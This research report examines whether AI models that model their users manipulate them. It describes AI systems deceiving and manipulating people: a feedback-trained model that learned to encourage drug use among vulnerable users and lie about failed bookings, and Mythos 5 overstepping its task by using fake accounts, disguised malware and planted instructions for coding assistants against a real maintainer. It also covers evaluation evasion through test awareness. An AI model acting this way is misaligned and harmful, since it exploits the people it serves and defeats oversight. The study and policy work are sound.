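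Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Barracuda that suggests tailoring does help. Spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. However, attackers save spear phishing for valuable targets and put more work into it, so tailoring can't explain the whole difference. The figure also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

Industry statistics from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the matter either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted just over a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, but that count doesn't measure how the attackers chose their words. Francia and colleagues conclude that the main reports measure phishing too differently to show whether it is becoming more targeted.

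Email experiments at one university therefore support the fifth premise, but there is little evidence yet from actual crimes. Records on computers that police seize from a scam operation could provide much better evidence, because they might show what information a model had about each target, what it wrote and who paid.

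## Manipulation that nobody asked for

In most of the tests so far, someone had told the model to persuade, deceive or draw people out. Such tests measure a model's capability rather than its propensity to do these things unprompted, and a model could be very capable of them but rarely do them unless told to. The question is whether ordinary training could give a model a reason to exploit the people it talks to.

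### How rewarding approval can teach targeting

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. When people like a reply, training makes similar replies more likely. The ratings have mostly come from paid annotators, but companies are increasingly interested in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing.

Suppose people tell a chatbot that they want to start drinking again. The chatbot can give an honest reply that discourages them or an indulgent one that says they deserve a drink. Most users approve of the honest reply more often, but 2% are easily swayed and prefer the indulgent one. The table gives invented approval rates for three ways of treating them.

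| How the chatbot replies | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from easily swayed users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Indulgently to everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Indulgently only to the easily swayed | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A chatbot that can't tell its users apart gets the most approval by being honest with everybody, but being able to tell them apart lets it gain another 1.2 points by indulging the 2%. That gain is V, the value of knowing the target, measured here in approval instead of successful persuasion. The chatbot can learn this behavior without anyone intending it, because its replies vary a little at random and training strengthens whichever ones each kind of user rewards.

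Accuracy can also determine whether indulging users raises or lowers the chatbot's overall approval. Indulging an easily swayed user raises approval by 60 points, and indulging an ordinary user lowers it by the same amount, so approval rises overall only if more than half of the people the chatbot indulges are easily swayed. If it spots 90% of the easily swayed users, it can mistake at most 1.8% of ordinary users for them before the strategy stops working.

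### Two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training does this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process. In most conversations, the same Llama model also played the users.

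At first, all the users rated bad behaviour highly, and the model learned it within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. When a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure, the model told them the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks when people asked whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and it agreed with political views, however extreme.

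Real users would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers then split the therapy users into two groups. They called users "gameable" if harmful replies could win their approval. Another model wrote background details implying that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages. The model could also identify these users from other differences in their backgrounds, without being told they were gullible.

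This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to use what it infers about a person against them without being asked to. But the researchers wrote the gameable users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist and doesn't measure how common they are. Real people also reveal themselves less clearly than a paragraph of background does. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, notes that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that establishing how well an argument works takes trials with people, because the effect depends on who the user is and what they already thought.

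Williams and colleagues did not run such a trial, because it would have been costly and, since the model was learning to encourage drug use, ethically questionable. They argue that ratings from real users may be easier to exploit than ratings from paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Why average scores missed it

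The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. General-purpose tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Average scores would be a poor guide even if the test users were realistic. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none. If the sample included one, the average could still look good after one bad conversation, unless the testers scored vulnerable users separately.

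As a remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved scores on standard tests. That could make matters worse, because a company relying on those scores might release the model with more confidence.

Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though not everywhere. In the booking conversations, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon discover a false booking, but they may never suspect that the model manipulated them into not making one.

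The researchers also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but anyone checking it for signs of malice would mostly have found concern for the user.

### Flattery, memory and attachment

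Sycophancy is a milder version of the same adaptation. To agree with someone, a model has to infer what they think, and in the political conversations it did so from how people phrased their questions. *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 paper listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. This may be because an open question gives the model less to agree with than a stated opinion does.

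A similar problem appeared in a real product, GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered people too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If a product stores a user's opinions, the model could use them to infer what the user wants to hear, even when the user asks a neutral question.

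OpenAI's case supports one part of the mechanism, that rewarding approval produces flattery, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues warn that memory could make such targeting possible, because users might train a model, perhaps unknowingly, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile.

Flattery may also lead people to become attached to a chatbot. In a four-week AISI study, about 2,000 adults used either relationship-seeking chatbots or more tool-like ones. Gausen compares the results to addiction, because people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots created the strongest attachment, so a company could not avoid the problem by removing only the most effusive ones.

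These results matter for training because a company that rewards return visits would count a user as a success even if they kept coming back with less and less pleasure. Attachment could also help a manipulator. People may tell more to a chatbot they feel close to, which would fit Zhan and colleagues' finding that sympathetic chatbots collected the most personal information. They may also stay when they would otherwise leave. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, users became slightly less willing to keep using a chatbot that argued with them, but an attached user might keep using it anyway. However, the attachment study compared styles of chatbot, so it doesn't show that knowing more about someone strengthens the attachment.

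### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI model set out to deceive a real person without being told to. UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and left the models connected to the internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

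In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The code needed a maintainer's approval. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model hid the malware inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and emailed the developers to press them to approve it.

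When another user warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 denied it, then replaced the code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the model's messages: "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

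AISI had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor told it not to. A mistake in some of the prompts led the model to believe that it couldn't complete the task without going beyond the intended limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because the model acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

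### What Mythos 5 understood about the maintainer

Some of this behaviour required modelling other people's minds. A fake reviewer helps only if the maintainer believes the reviewer is real and values a second opinion. Disguising malware as a bug fix, and later passing it off as a mistake, depends on predicting what someone will find innocent. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have used planning theory of mind without anyone telling it which beliefs to create.

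There is less evidence that the model tailored its approach to this maintainer. It looked up the developers' public profiles, according to The Record, but false endorsements and insistent emails are ordinary pressure tactics that could work on almost any maintainer. The strongest evidence of tailoring is that the model saw that the maintainer used AI coding assistants and planted hidden instructions for them. Even that exploited the maintainer's choice of software more than anything the maintainer believed or wanted. Nobody tried a generic approach on the same person, so the incident can't show whether the research helped.

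Mythos 5 also mistook the maintainer, a real person, for a simulated character in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked into why. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited the project's CLAUDE.md, a file that many human programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. In 12% of the answers, the model took the clock's 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026.

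The researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the task. But when left to continue the task, it went ahead with the attack in every trial, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

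Mythos 5 could describe the maintainer correctly when asked and then act as if it never had. Better information about people therefore won't necessarily protect them.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because all the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data. Two years earlier, Williams and colleagues had described similar reasoning in a much smaller model that they had trained by rewarding it for a user's thumbs up. Mythos 5, by contrast, was apparently trying to get past the maintainer to finish a task.

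### Do newer models do it less?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. This is the best evidence that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to such behaviour.

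The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models considered this much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the lower rates.

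By contrast, OpenAI's newer models attempted delivery more often. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities as part of its attacks. But in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra also correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it might be more careful when it thinks real people are involved.

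When explaining why they stopped, Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account, so it might have attacked even more often if attacking had been easier. GPT-5.5 also gave mostly practical reasons, which makes its perfect record less reassuring.

All of these rates come from hacking challenges in which the people at risk were not part of the conversation, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot treats its own users over months of private conversation. A model that would never send malware to a maintainer might still tell a lonely user that they deserve a drink. In those private conversations, the reward may be approval, and the model may understand the person much more accurately.

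## Measuring how much user modelling adds to the risk

Suppose two shop chatbots each persuade 27.5% of customers to buy a warranty they don't need. One gives every customer the same pitch. The other tailors its pitch to each customer and would persuade only 18% if it knew nothing about them. Their persuasion scores are identical, but deleting the customer records would cut the second chatbot's warranty sales by about a third and leave the first's unchanged.

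A persuasion score therefore can't show that user modelling is the cause. Comparing AI with human persuaders can't either, because they differ in speed, message length and number of facts as well as in what they know about the target. To isolate the effect of user modelling, an experiment has to vary only what the persuader knows about the target.

### A design with six groups

Every participant first answers the same questions about their circumstances, opinions and worries. The researchers then randomly give each participant's persuader no profile, that participant's answers, or another participant's answers. In each condition, only half the persuaders may ask questions. The model, its goal and its message length stay the same throughout.

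| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Own profile and no profile, without questions | What a supplied profile adds in total |
| Own profile and another person's, without questions | Whether the gain depends on the profile fitting the target |
| Another person's profile and no profile, without questions | What having any profile does, even a wrong one |
| Questions and no questions, without a profile | What asking adds |
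| Own profile and no profile, with questions | What a profile adds for a persuader that can also ask |

The wrong profiles are necessary because a profile can change a message in ways that don't depend on its accuracy. A model that has read forty lines about someone may write more warmly or choose more concrete examples, and any reader might respond to that. If another person's profile works as well as the target's own, the persuader has gained from having details rather than from understanding the target.

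The earlier example, with half the targets of type F and half of type G, shows what to expect if persuasion depends on understanding the target and the persuader treats whatever profile it receives as accurate.

| What the persuader has | Success if it always reads the type correctly | Success if it is right 74% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 18% | 18% |
| Target's own profile | 27.5% | 21.65% |
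| Another person's profile | 16.25% | 16.25% |

The wrong profiles in this table come from shuffling the real ones, so half the targets still get a profile of the right type by chance. Giving every target an opposite profile would exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, as the earlier comparison of matched and mismatched messages did.

A test of tailoring needs a comparison group without a profile, even if it also has one with wrong profiles. In Hackenburg and Margetts's test on support for NATO, messages tailored to true profiles did better than those tailored to false ones, but the generic message did best. Comparing only the true and false profiles would have made tailoring look helpful. MindGames compared persuaders with and without a profile but didn't test any with a wrong profile.

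The persuader without a profile should also have a strong message, because a weak one will make tailoring look more effective than it is. The researchers should first test several generic messages on other people and give the persuader the best one.

Questions are harder to control than profiles because people volunteer information. For example, a target may mention, without being asked, that she lost money on something similar last year. A strict no-questions condition would make the persuader write all its messages before seeing any reply.

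Asking questions might also persuade people in itself, if they warm to someone who takes an interest in them. To check, researchers could have one copy of the model ask the questions and another write the final pitch without seeing the answers. If that pitch works as well as one written with the answers, the questions built rapport but supplied no useful knowledge.

The comparison in which both persuaders may ask questions is the closest to how a real assistant is used, but it is also the easiest to misread. A profile might add little even though user modelling matters a great deal, because the persuader can learn the same things by asking. The evidence for user modelling would then be a large difference between persuaders that may ask questions and persuaders that may not.

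### Accuracy, uplift and harm

If the success rate doesn't rise, measuring how accurately the persuader models its targets can help explain why. Researchers could collect 30 answers from each target, give the persuader 20 of them, and afterwards have a copy of the persuader predict the other ten. They should use a copy because asking the persuader itself what its target wants could prompt it to take into account something it would otherwise have ignored. The copy's predictions have to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

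Poor predictions would suggest that the persuader didn't understand the target. If its predictions were good but there was still no uplift, that would suggest it couldn't use what it knew, or that people differ little in what persuades them.

Percentage points are the best unit for reporting the uplift. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% both double the rate, but the first adds one victim per hundred people and the second adds thirty.

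Akbulut and colleagues counted a success whenever someone moved toward the option that the model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was promoting, whether or not the move harmed that person. In their finance task, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, while the model argued for one of the two. Moving money into the risky fund might hurt a retired person but suit a 25-year-old. To measure harm, researchers could ask people beforehand how much they can afford to lose, then judge the final choice against that answer.

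Harm to a person's judgement needs its own measure. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuader was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups was correlated with more.

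None of the eight techniques depends on knowing the target. A warning about burglars counts as an appeal to fear whether or not the listener has just had a break-in. The same method could test for user modelling if the judge also recorded whether each appeal used a detail from the profile.

Averages can mislead here too, as they did with the gameable users. Suppose 2% of targets are very lonely, and a persuader who knows this succeeds with 68% of them instead of 18%. If the rate for everyone else stays at 18%, the average rises only to 19%. An experiment should therefore report results separately for the people most likely to be vulnerable.

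The researchers must name these subgroups in advance. If they test 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% level and tailoring has no effect on any of them, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will seem to show an effect.

### How many people it takes

Researchers normally plan an experiment around two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that if tailoring makes no difference, the test will wrongly report one in 5% of experiments. Power of 80% means that if tailoring has the expected effect, the test will detect it in 80% of experiments. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

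n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups. For a rise from 18% to 27.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.1994) / 0.095², or about 300 people per group.

| How well the persuader reads the target | Success rate | People per group | People in six groups |
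|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 27.5% | 300 | 1,800 |
| Right 74% of the time | 21.65% | 1,870 | 11,200 |
| Right 57% of the time, tailoring only when it guesses F | 18.6% | 60,000 | 360,000 |

The last row uses the unrounded success rate of 18.625% because rounding matters at this size. The number of people needed grows so fast because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

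Testing whether a profile matters less when the persuader can ask questions takes even more people, because it means comparing two uplifts, each of which is a difference between two groups. Detecting a change of 3.65 points in the uplift would take roughly 3,700 people in each of the four groups.

If the outcome is an opinion on a scale, researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for what people thought at the start. When opinions before and after correlate at 0.7, this removes about half the random variation (0.7² = 0.49) and so about half the participants. Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people helps far more. In the example with lonely targets, an experiment that looked only at the average would need about 24,000 people per group to detect the one-point rise. For detecting a jump from 18% to 68% among lonely people, the formula gives only 12 per group.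 The formula is unreliable for numbers that small, but even 30 lonely people would turn up in a random sample of about 1,500.

### What a null result can rule out

If tailored and generic messages both succeeded 18% of the time in an experiment with 300 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −6 to +6 points. A gain of 9.5 points would then be unlikely, so the persuader probably doesn't read people perfectly. But if the true gain were 3.65 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about four times in five.

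Small experiments also overestimate the effects they find. With 300 people per group, a difference has to exceed about six points to be significant. If the true gain is 3.65 points, any significant gain in such an experiment will therefore be much too large. Published estimates will also be too large if journals mostly publish significant results.

The German phishing experiment also lacked statistical power despite its thousands of emails, because its fairest comparison included only 264 generic emails written by AI. If tailoring really raises clicks by the 3.6 points observed, that comparison had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. Two groups of about 950 emails each would have had an 80% chance.

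Researchers learn more by asking whether an experiment can rule out an uplift large enough to matter than by asking whether an uplift is significant. They should decide how large that is before they start, based on the threat. A gain of 0.6 percentage points would matter little to someone selling warranties in one shop, but it would give a fraudster who writes to a million people about 6,000 more victims. No affordable trial would be likely to detect a gain that small. Measuring accuracy helps because showing that a persuader reads its targets correctly 74% of the time may take far fewer participants than detecting the resulting uplift.

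### Simulated targets, small stakes and single sessions

Language models can play the targets, which would make even 360,000 conversations affordable. Researchers can also set a simulated target's beliefs exactly and expose it to lies that would be wrong to tell a real person. But a simulated target's response to manipulation depends on what its model has learned about how people respond, which may be wrong. In artificial dialogues that Akbulut and colleagues generated, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often than it did with real participants, so simulating people can distort the persuader's behaviour as well as the target's. Simulated targets are best used to search for conditions in which tailoring seems to help, which researchers can then test on people.

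In studies with human participants, the conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. Akbulut and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and actions, including whether they donated part of a bonus of about $3 to a cause or staked another small bonus on their investment plan. On public policy, talking to the AI changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition than reading one-sided information cards did, but it had no significant effect on donations. In the finance task, it made people more likely to stake money. In the health task, where participants chose between invented food supplements, it had no significant effect on either kind of action.

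Even real payments may be too small to show what people would do with their savings. Linch (2026) makes this objection in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* to the experiment in which AI outdid professional canvassers for Save the Children, because the donations were fractions of a pound.

A single session probably favours the generic message, since the persuader has had little time to learn about anyone. Over several weeks, an assistant could learn far more, and researchers could measure both its accuracy and its uplift each week to see whether they rise together. Such a study would need many participants. If 30% drop out, finishing with 1,870 per group means recruiting about 2,670. If the subject comes up with only half of the participants, the average effect halves and each group needs about 7,200 people before allowing for dropouts.

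A harder problem is that researchers can't get informed consent to manipulation without telling people that a chatbot may attempt it, which will probably make them resist it more. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health tasks that they were testing a new platform, and the charities, funds and supplements were all invented. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, and had to pass a quiz on it.

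Linch describes a study run without such limits. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The accounts outperformed about 98% of the forum's users. OpenAI had paid contractors to rate arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, and placed it at around the 78th percentile. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's is based on contractors' ratings and the Zurich figure on how often people on the forum changed their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic because of the deception, since real manipulators lie too.

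Giving a persuader the wrong participant's profile adds a privacy problem, because the persuader might reveal that person's debts or illness to someone else. Researchers would have to remove identifying details and get participants' permission for this specific use. They can limit financial harm by having the persuader try to win money that the experiment provided, then returning any losses at the end. They should also check that the debriefing worked by asking participants again a few weeks later what they believe.

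### What developers and regulators test now

Google has published the most detailed experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The framework calls this level exploratory and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

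Crossing a lower "alert threshold" signals that a model may be approaching the critical level and leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

Google defines added harm as harm compared with a world without generative AI. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar baseline, since their control group read information cards instead of talking to a model. This baseline is reasonable for testing whether a chatbot is dangerous, but it doesn't separate the effect of adjusting to the person from the effects of other things a chatbot can do that a card can't, such as answering questions and supplying more facts. The researchers did not vary what the model knew about participants, and they leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

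Their results also suggest that testing a single population would not be enough. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Dividing the 10,101 participants among three subjects, three countries and three conditions left only about 370 in each group. In the running example, a test with groups of that size could detect the benefit of perfect knowledge but would usually miss the benefit of a guess that is right 74% of the time.

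OpenAI moved in the other direction when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities the company tracks, leaving three categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's reason, that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and calls the argument unconvincing. The previous version rated persuasion as critical only when a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model could fall far short of that and still be very good at defrauding the few people it understood best.

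The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also criticised the update, objecting that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Such tests matter for user modelling because fine-tuning made models much better at reading their targets in the UK AI Security Institute's guessing game.

OpenAI has since addressed harmful manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules. The framework defines the risk mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference. It sets capability levels for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, because OpenAI believes that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

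Monitoring has advantages over laboratory studies because the users are real, they have something to lose, and their conversations can continue for months. But it can't show why someone gave in to a manipulative chatbot. To learn whether the chatbot's memory contributed, the company would have to switch that memory off for a random sample of users and compare them with the rest.

Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model gets tools for posting on simulated social media, where it has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so refusals don't hide what it can do.

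Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the version of Mythos 5.1 it covers scored in the range the company associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated. The score covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't separate the effect of personalised targeting from that of persuasive writing or persistence. Running the same campaign with correct, shuffled and missing information about the simulated voters would help isolate the effect of targeting, and it would be cheap and raise few ethical problems because no real people are involved.

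The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to naming user modelling as a risk. Its safety chapter, which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess this risk and three others. The code doesn't require them to measure separately how much personalised targeting adds to the risk, so a developer could use one overall persuasion score.

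Some of the code's general testing rules would nevertheless favour the six-group design. Tests should match how people are likely to use the model, which implies that an assistant with memory should be tested with stored information about the user. The code also lists adequate samples, statistical power and control of confounding factors among the ways to show that a result is sound. But its guidance on time suits shorter studies. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and eight weeks of exposure alone would take 40.

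A large developer could recruit enough people. Six groups of 1,870 make about 11,200 participants, roughly a tenth more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited, though that would cover only one subject and one population.

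## Safeguards, and what each one costs

To exploit someone with a tailored message, a system has to learn about them, store what it learns and use it to choose the message. The person then has to act on that message. A safeguard can interrupt any of these steps, but a good tutor or doctor's assistant goes through the same steps.

The formula for the value of knowing the target applies to helpful messages too. Messages A and B in the earlier example could be two explanations of a cancer treatment, where a message "works" if the patient understands it. A rule that kept all systems from learning about people would then lower the share of patients who understand by up to 9.5 points, just as it would lower a fraudster's success rate.

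An honest assistant can recover some of that loss by asking. Patients have good reason to say how much they want to know, and in the experiment with couples, asking partners improved predictions far more than imagining their perspective did. A fraudster can also ask, but has to hide why. Limits on what a system infers or keeps without the person's knowledge therefore hinder honest uses less than limits on all personalisation would.

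### Limits on inference and memory

A developer can train a model not to infer sensitive traits such as illness, religion or sexuality. This probably protects people less than it seems to, because other clues can reveal a trait, as they did in Staab and colleagues' tests of anonymised text. A model that never writes the word "diabetic" may also still represent the illness internally and adjust its answers accordingly. And a shop that knows a customer buys glucose tablets can tailor its sales pitch without a diagnosis.

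A rule against inferring a user's health or emotional state would block much useful help, because medicine and teaching depend on such inferences. An assistant forbidden to infer illness couldn't tell someone who describes constant thirst and weight loss to get a blood test, and one forbidden to infer despair could miss that a user is suicidal. A narrower rule would let the model use the inference in its answer but bar the product from storing it or passing it to advertisers.

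Short retention limits what a product can build up about a user. Suppose someone mentions their overdraft in one month out of five and their vegetarian diet in nine months out of ten. A product that keeps a year of conversations has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of holding a mention of the overdraft, while one that keeps only the last month has a 20% chance. For the diet, the chances are almost 100% and 90%. Deleting old conversations therefore mostly removes what people rarely mention, which may include their most sensitive problems, and keeps much of what makes an assistant convenient. However, it also removes important facts that someone mentioned only once, such as a penicillin allergy.

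A company could get round a retention limit by deleting the conversations and keeping a summary. It could even keep a short list of numbers, like the one extracted in the work on belief self-distillation, that nobody would recognise as a record about a person. A useful limit has to cover both the conversations and anything the company derives from them.

Separating contexts means, for example, that an assistant can't use someone's medical conversations when helping them shop. This blocks a sales pitch aimed at a frightened patient. It would also stop the assistant from warning someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that the herbal supplement in their basket could interfere with it. Letting users choose to share a fact between contexts avoids some of this harm, but only if they know the fact matters.

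Companies can also show users the model's picture of them and let them correct it, as Chen and colleagues did with their TalkTuner dashboard. But corrections also make the picture more accurate for anyone who wants to exploit the user. Users therefore need to be able to delete the picture or switch it off, too.

### Limits on use

A model could refuse to research a private person for someone who plans to deceive that person, but people rarely state such a plan. Someone can ask for a biography in one conversation and a friendly email in another. GPT-4 wrote most of the phishing emails that researchers requested, even when each request as a whole was malicious. Refusing all research on private people would block more fraud, but it would also deny a woman one of her few defences against romance fraud, which is checking whether the man she met online is who he says he is.

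Training a model not to exploit vulnerable people targets its propensity to do so. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results, and one sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Another option is to change who rates the replies. In the example of the chatbot and the drinkers, indulging the easily swayed 2% raised approval because those users rated the replies themselves. If people who are not easily swayed rated every conversation, and approved of honest replies 80% of the time and indulgent ones 20%, the same strategy would lower approval from 80% to 78.8%, which would remove the incentive to single out vulnerable users.

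Such raters have to be paid, unlike users who click thumbs-up, and they may misjudge what a distressed person needs. A model could also learn to treat every sign of distress as a danger and send a grieving user to a helpline when he only wanted help with a eulogy. This training also doesn't stop a fraudster who instructs the model to manipulate people, unless the model learns to refuse such instructions.

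Monitoring a whole account can reveal abuse that isn't visible in a single conversation. One request to summarise a stranger's career looks innocent, but it looks suspicious if the same account looks up 400 strangers and writes each of them an email about an unpaid invoice. An attacker can make this harder to detect by spreading the work over many accounts or companies. Recruiters and charity fundraisers also look up and write to hundreds of strangers, so an alarm based only on volume would flag them too. Checking what the messages ask for would separate these cases better, but it requires the company to inspect private conversations.

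None of these limits applies to an open model that an attacker runs on their own computer. The attacker has no account to suspend, can keep records indefinitely, and can train the model further to remove refusals. Limits on what assistants remember still help, because a downloaded model doesn't come with records of the target's private conversations.

### What European law forbids

A company can drop a voluntary limit when it becomes inconvenient, but the European Union's AI Act makes some limits compulsory. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

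The manipulation ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour, in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a plain-language guide from the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), explains that the ban applies only if the system uses such a technique, gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm. That harm can be serious for one person or serious because it affects many.

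According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the system need only be reasonably likely to cause it. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether small effects add up, and how vulnerable the victims are.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The disability network EPR explains that it applies when a system distorts people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or specific socio-economic situation. Loneliness and grief are not on that list. A chatbot that exploits a lonely 40-year-old with a good salary might therefore fall outside this ban, though the manipulation ban could still apply.

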